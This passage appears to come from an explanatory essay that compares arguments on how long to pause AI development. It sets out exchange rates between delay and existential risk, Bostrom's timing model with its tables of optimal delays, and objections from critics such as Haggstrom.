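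In another online discussion, a commenter would accept a one-year delay in return for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in existential risk. This is an exchange rate, not an estimate of the background hazard. At that rate, a five-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by at least half a percentage point. The commenter thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. If AI risk is near 10%, that would be a reduction of about five points, far more than needed.

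Most of the 0.1 points comes from the chance that something goes wrong outside AI during the delay. The commenter assumed a government already working hard on alignment, and put the chance of a shock that might leave worse people in charge at around 1% a year. If such a shock raised AI risk by ten points, that alone would account for the full 0.1 points. When the commenter counted only the people who die while waiting, about 0.7% of the population a year, the rate dropped to 0.002 points. That rate implies that humanity's survival is worth about 350 times the lives of everyone now alive.

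An opponent in the same exchange thought the common-sense rate was closer to one percentage point a year. At that rate, a five-year pause that cut AI risk from 10% to 5% would only break even. The opponent cited high spending on health care, low spending on preventing extinction, low savings and falling birth rates. The commenter replied that people care less about deaths in old age than about their children growing up. The two disagreed even more about facts, because the opponent doubted that even a long delay would reduce existential risk more than slightly. A third participant thought society would insist on a rate nearer 0.01 points, since no government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner.

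In a 2023 Astral Codex Ten blog post about a debate on pausing AI, the writer Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He thought that without AI, there was at least a 50% chance that humanity would be "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. A 50% risk over a century equals a constant risk of 0.69% a year, more than seven times the sum of Ord's non-AI figures.

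Alexander thought short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the odds without adding much risk of collapse, and he did not conclude that AI should go faster. This fits his view that the other dangers, mainly bioweapons and social decline, will take a few generations to become critical. Five years at 0.69% a year would add 3.4%, but on his account the next five years are much safer than average. His 50% figure also counts poverty and misrule from which a country could recover, so it isn't an estimate of existential risk. One critic found the evidence for collapse very weak, because slower scientific progress is not decline and the costs of services such as education have risen alongside growth for two centuries. Alexander's figure is mainly an argument against a permanent ban.

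Arturo Macias (2023), by contrast, argues in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* that accelerating AI is the only prudent strategy. He considers nuclear war one of the most likely causes of death for someone his age in the Northern Hemisphere (he was born in 1977). He hopes an artificial intelligence could govern better than people do and settle conflicts between states. His follow-up, *World and Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that an AI pause "is not advisable".

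Macias gives no yearly figure, but a commenter calculated that nuclear war would need at least a 0.2% chance a year of killing a 45-year-old to be the biggest single threat to someone that age, since about 0.5% of them die each year. The commenter found that believable but still wanted a pause, because some people would survive a nuclear war. If one war in fifty is existential, as Ord's figures imply, a 0.2% yearly risk of nuclear war means a 0.004% yearly existential risk. Even if every such war were existential, a pause that starts with AI risk at 10% would need to lower that risk by only 0.18 points a year to offset the risk from war.

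Macias replied that survival is not enough. He expects a nuclear war to leave militarised, totalitarian states that keep fighting, one of which would eventually build advanced AI for war. This is a serious reason to fear a nuclear war during a pause, but it does not show how likely one is or how much a pause would lower AI risk. He also thinks AI risk is remote, because an AI that destroyed its makers would spread through space and astronomers see no sign of that, whereas a nuclear war would leave nothing for them to see. The commenter answered that nobody would see such an AI coming if it spread at close to the speed of light.

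### Bostrom's count of every death

Before he turns to timing, Bostrom considers a simpler choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. He again compares 40 more years of life without it to 1,400 with it, a figure that assumes medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

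(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards was also twice as good. The threshold also assumes that the only alternative to launching is never launching. In the timing model, where people can wait, it was only 32% if safety improved by 5% a year. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, then, someone who faces a 90% risk and can wait should not launch.

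The timing model's hazard of 2.5% a year (1 in 40) is about 27 times the sum of Ord's non-AI risks and 25,000 times the natural extinction rate. Almost all of it is age and disease, so someone who accepts Bostrom's standard can ignore the dispute over nuclear war and pandemics. These are the best delays from his formula:

| AI risk at the start | Safety work removes 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
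|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 5 weeks | 1.6 years |
| 20% | none | none | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

McAleese assumes a risk that starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year. These inputs favour a delay of 50 years by his own standard, but no delay by the one used here.

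Bostrom then adds refinements, some of which lengthen the best delay and some of which shorten it. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best delay is 8.8 years. It grows to about 15 years if people discount later years by 3% a year, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay shrinks to about 6 years. Aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens it again.

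The rate of safety progress may also vary. Bostrom supposes that progress is very rapid for weeks or months after AGI arrives, fast for about a year after that, moderate for several years and then very slow for a long time. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts months or a few years. If developers can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, reaching it sooner is often best because rapid safety progress then starts earlier.

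In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. Developers then do best by setting no fixed launch date, launching early after repeated passes and waiting longer after failures. They can use the tests to identify a terrible system, but not to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom adds that the tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

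The best launch date differs from person to person. If safety improves by 5% a year, the formula implies that the best time to launch is when AI risk is 66% for someone with ten years left to live, and 23% for someone with sixty. Bostrom therefore thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose. Medical progress would favour a later one. He thinks a launch 50 years from now might be best if people became confident that treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years.

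The model's constant 2.5% annual death rate overstates the deaths during a short pause. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to a little under 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model's rate is about three times higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people now alive will die decades from now. Under the model, an AI risk of 10% would have to fall by 2.2 points to justify a first year of waiting. At the actual death rate, 0.6 points would be enough. For a risk of 50%, the necessary reduction is 0.3 points instead of 1.2, so McAleese's one point a year would justify waiting, at least at first.

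### Objections to the model

Many critics reject the standard itself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the model counts only people now alive, and mostly considers their well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

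Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, that is, of making the bold claim that AI should move fast and, when challenged, retreating to the modest claim that he only worked out what follows from one moral view. Bostrom states in the paper that his analysis supports no particular policy, and in online discussion he said that he does not hold that moral view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a sounder view, and that philosophers often learn something by working out the parts separately. But he also sums up the paper in the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which readers will naturally take as advice.

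A related objection is that people now alive care whether humanity continues. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on current citizens than on distant generations. His critic accepted that but rightly pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. Another reader recalculated the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch comes after nearly 22 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch drops from 32% to 16%. Waiting longer than the optimum reduces life expectancy only slightly at first, so even a modest concern for the future lowers the risk considerably.

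The same reader attacked the 97% threshold through one of Bostrom's footnotes, which lets the risk represent the expected share of people killed. Under that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies has the same value in the model as the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and the first is worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it will probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that the threshold only marks the risk below which launching raises life expectancy and does not make a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The reader answered that the fuller model has the same problem, since launching can be the best choice under it at a risk of 32%.

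Raising the timing model's 1,400-year figure, which may seem arbitrary, to a million years would not remove the case for delay. It would raise the 97% threshold to almost 100%, but it would shorten the 8.8-year delay only to 8.2 years, because 1,400 years already makes the later death rate tiny. The model also does not imply endless postponement. If the formula gives a three-year delay today, it will give two years next year, because AI risk will have fallen by then. Bostrom still worries about endless postponement, because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting.

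Other critics say the model leaves out some outcomes. It treats immediate death as the worst result, though a few people who controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom also gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend lives without superintelligence, although he agrees that this would favour waiting. Both omissions make an early launch look better than it should.

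### Where the disagreement lies

The fourth column of the table shows how much AI risk would have to fall to justify one more year of waiting. For McAleese, the forum test, Alexander and Bostrom, this figure follows from the inputs in the second and third columns. For the commenter and the opponent, it is the exchange rate each of them gave.

| Position | AI risk | Cost of a year's delay | Fall in AI risk needed | Verdict |
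|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 50% in 2022 | 0.09% existential risk | 0.05 points | Delay, but not for centuries |
| Forum test | 10%, supposed | 0.1% existential risk, supposed | 0.09 points | Delay ten years if AI risk falls below 9% |
| Commenter | Not given | Mainly outside shocks | 0.1 points | A well-timed pause of up to five years |
| The commenter's opponent | Not given | Lives lost while waiting | About 1 point | A pause is hard to justify |
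| Alexander | 20% | Up to 0.69%, social decline included | 0.55 points | Short, carefully designed pauses |
| Macias | Remote | Nuclear war, no figure | Not given | Speed up |
| Bostrom | 10%, as an example | 2.5% of people die | 2.2 points | Reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly |

Alexander and McAleese disagree about how large the other dangers are. Bostrom's figure is higher than either of theirs because he counts ordinary deaths. The commenter and the opponent disagree about whose losses matter and how fast AI risk would fall. To separate these questions, the next table starts every case at an AI risk of 20% and varies only the losses from waiting and the speed of safety progress.

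| Cost of waiting | Best delay if AI risk halves every five years | Best delay if AI risk falls by 1% of its level a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% a year (McAleese's state risks) | 49 years | 414 years |
| 0.1% a year (the forum test) | 24 years | 79 years |
| 0.69% a year (Alexander's figure, spread evenly) | 10 years | none |
| 2.5% a year (Bostrom) | 2 years | none |

If a pause could halve AI risk in five years, as the commenter believes, even Bostrom's formula supports waiting two years. People who accept that rate of progress can disagree about nuclear war and future generations and still agree on a short pause. If the risk falls by only 1% of its level each year, those disagreements would lead some people to wait decades or centuries and others not to wait at all.

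These calculations also assume that everyone stops, and unpaused actors would shorten most of the delays in both columns.
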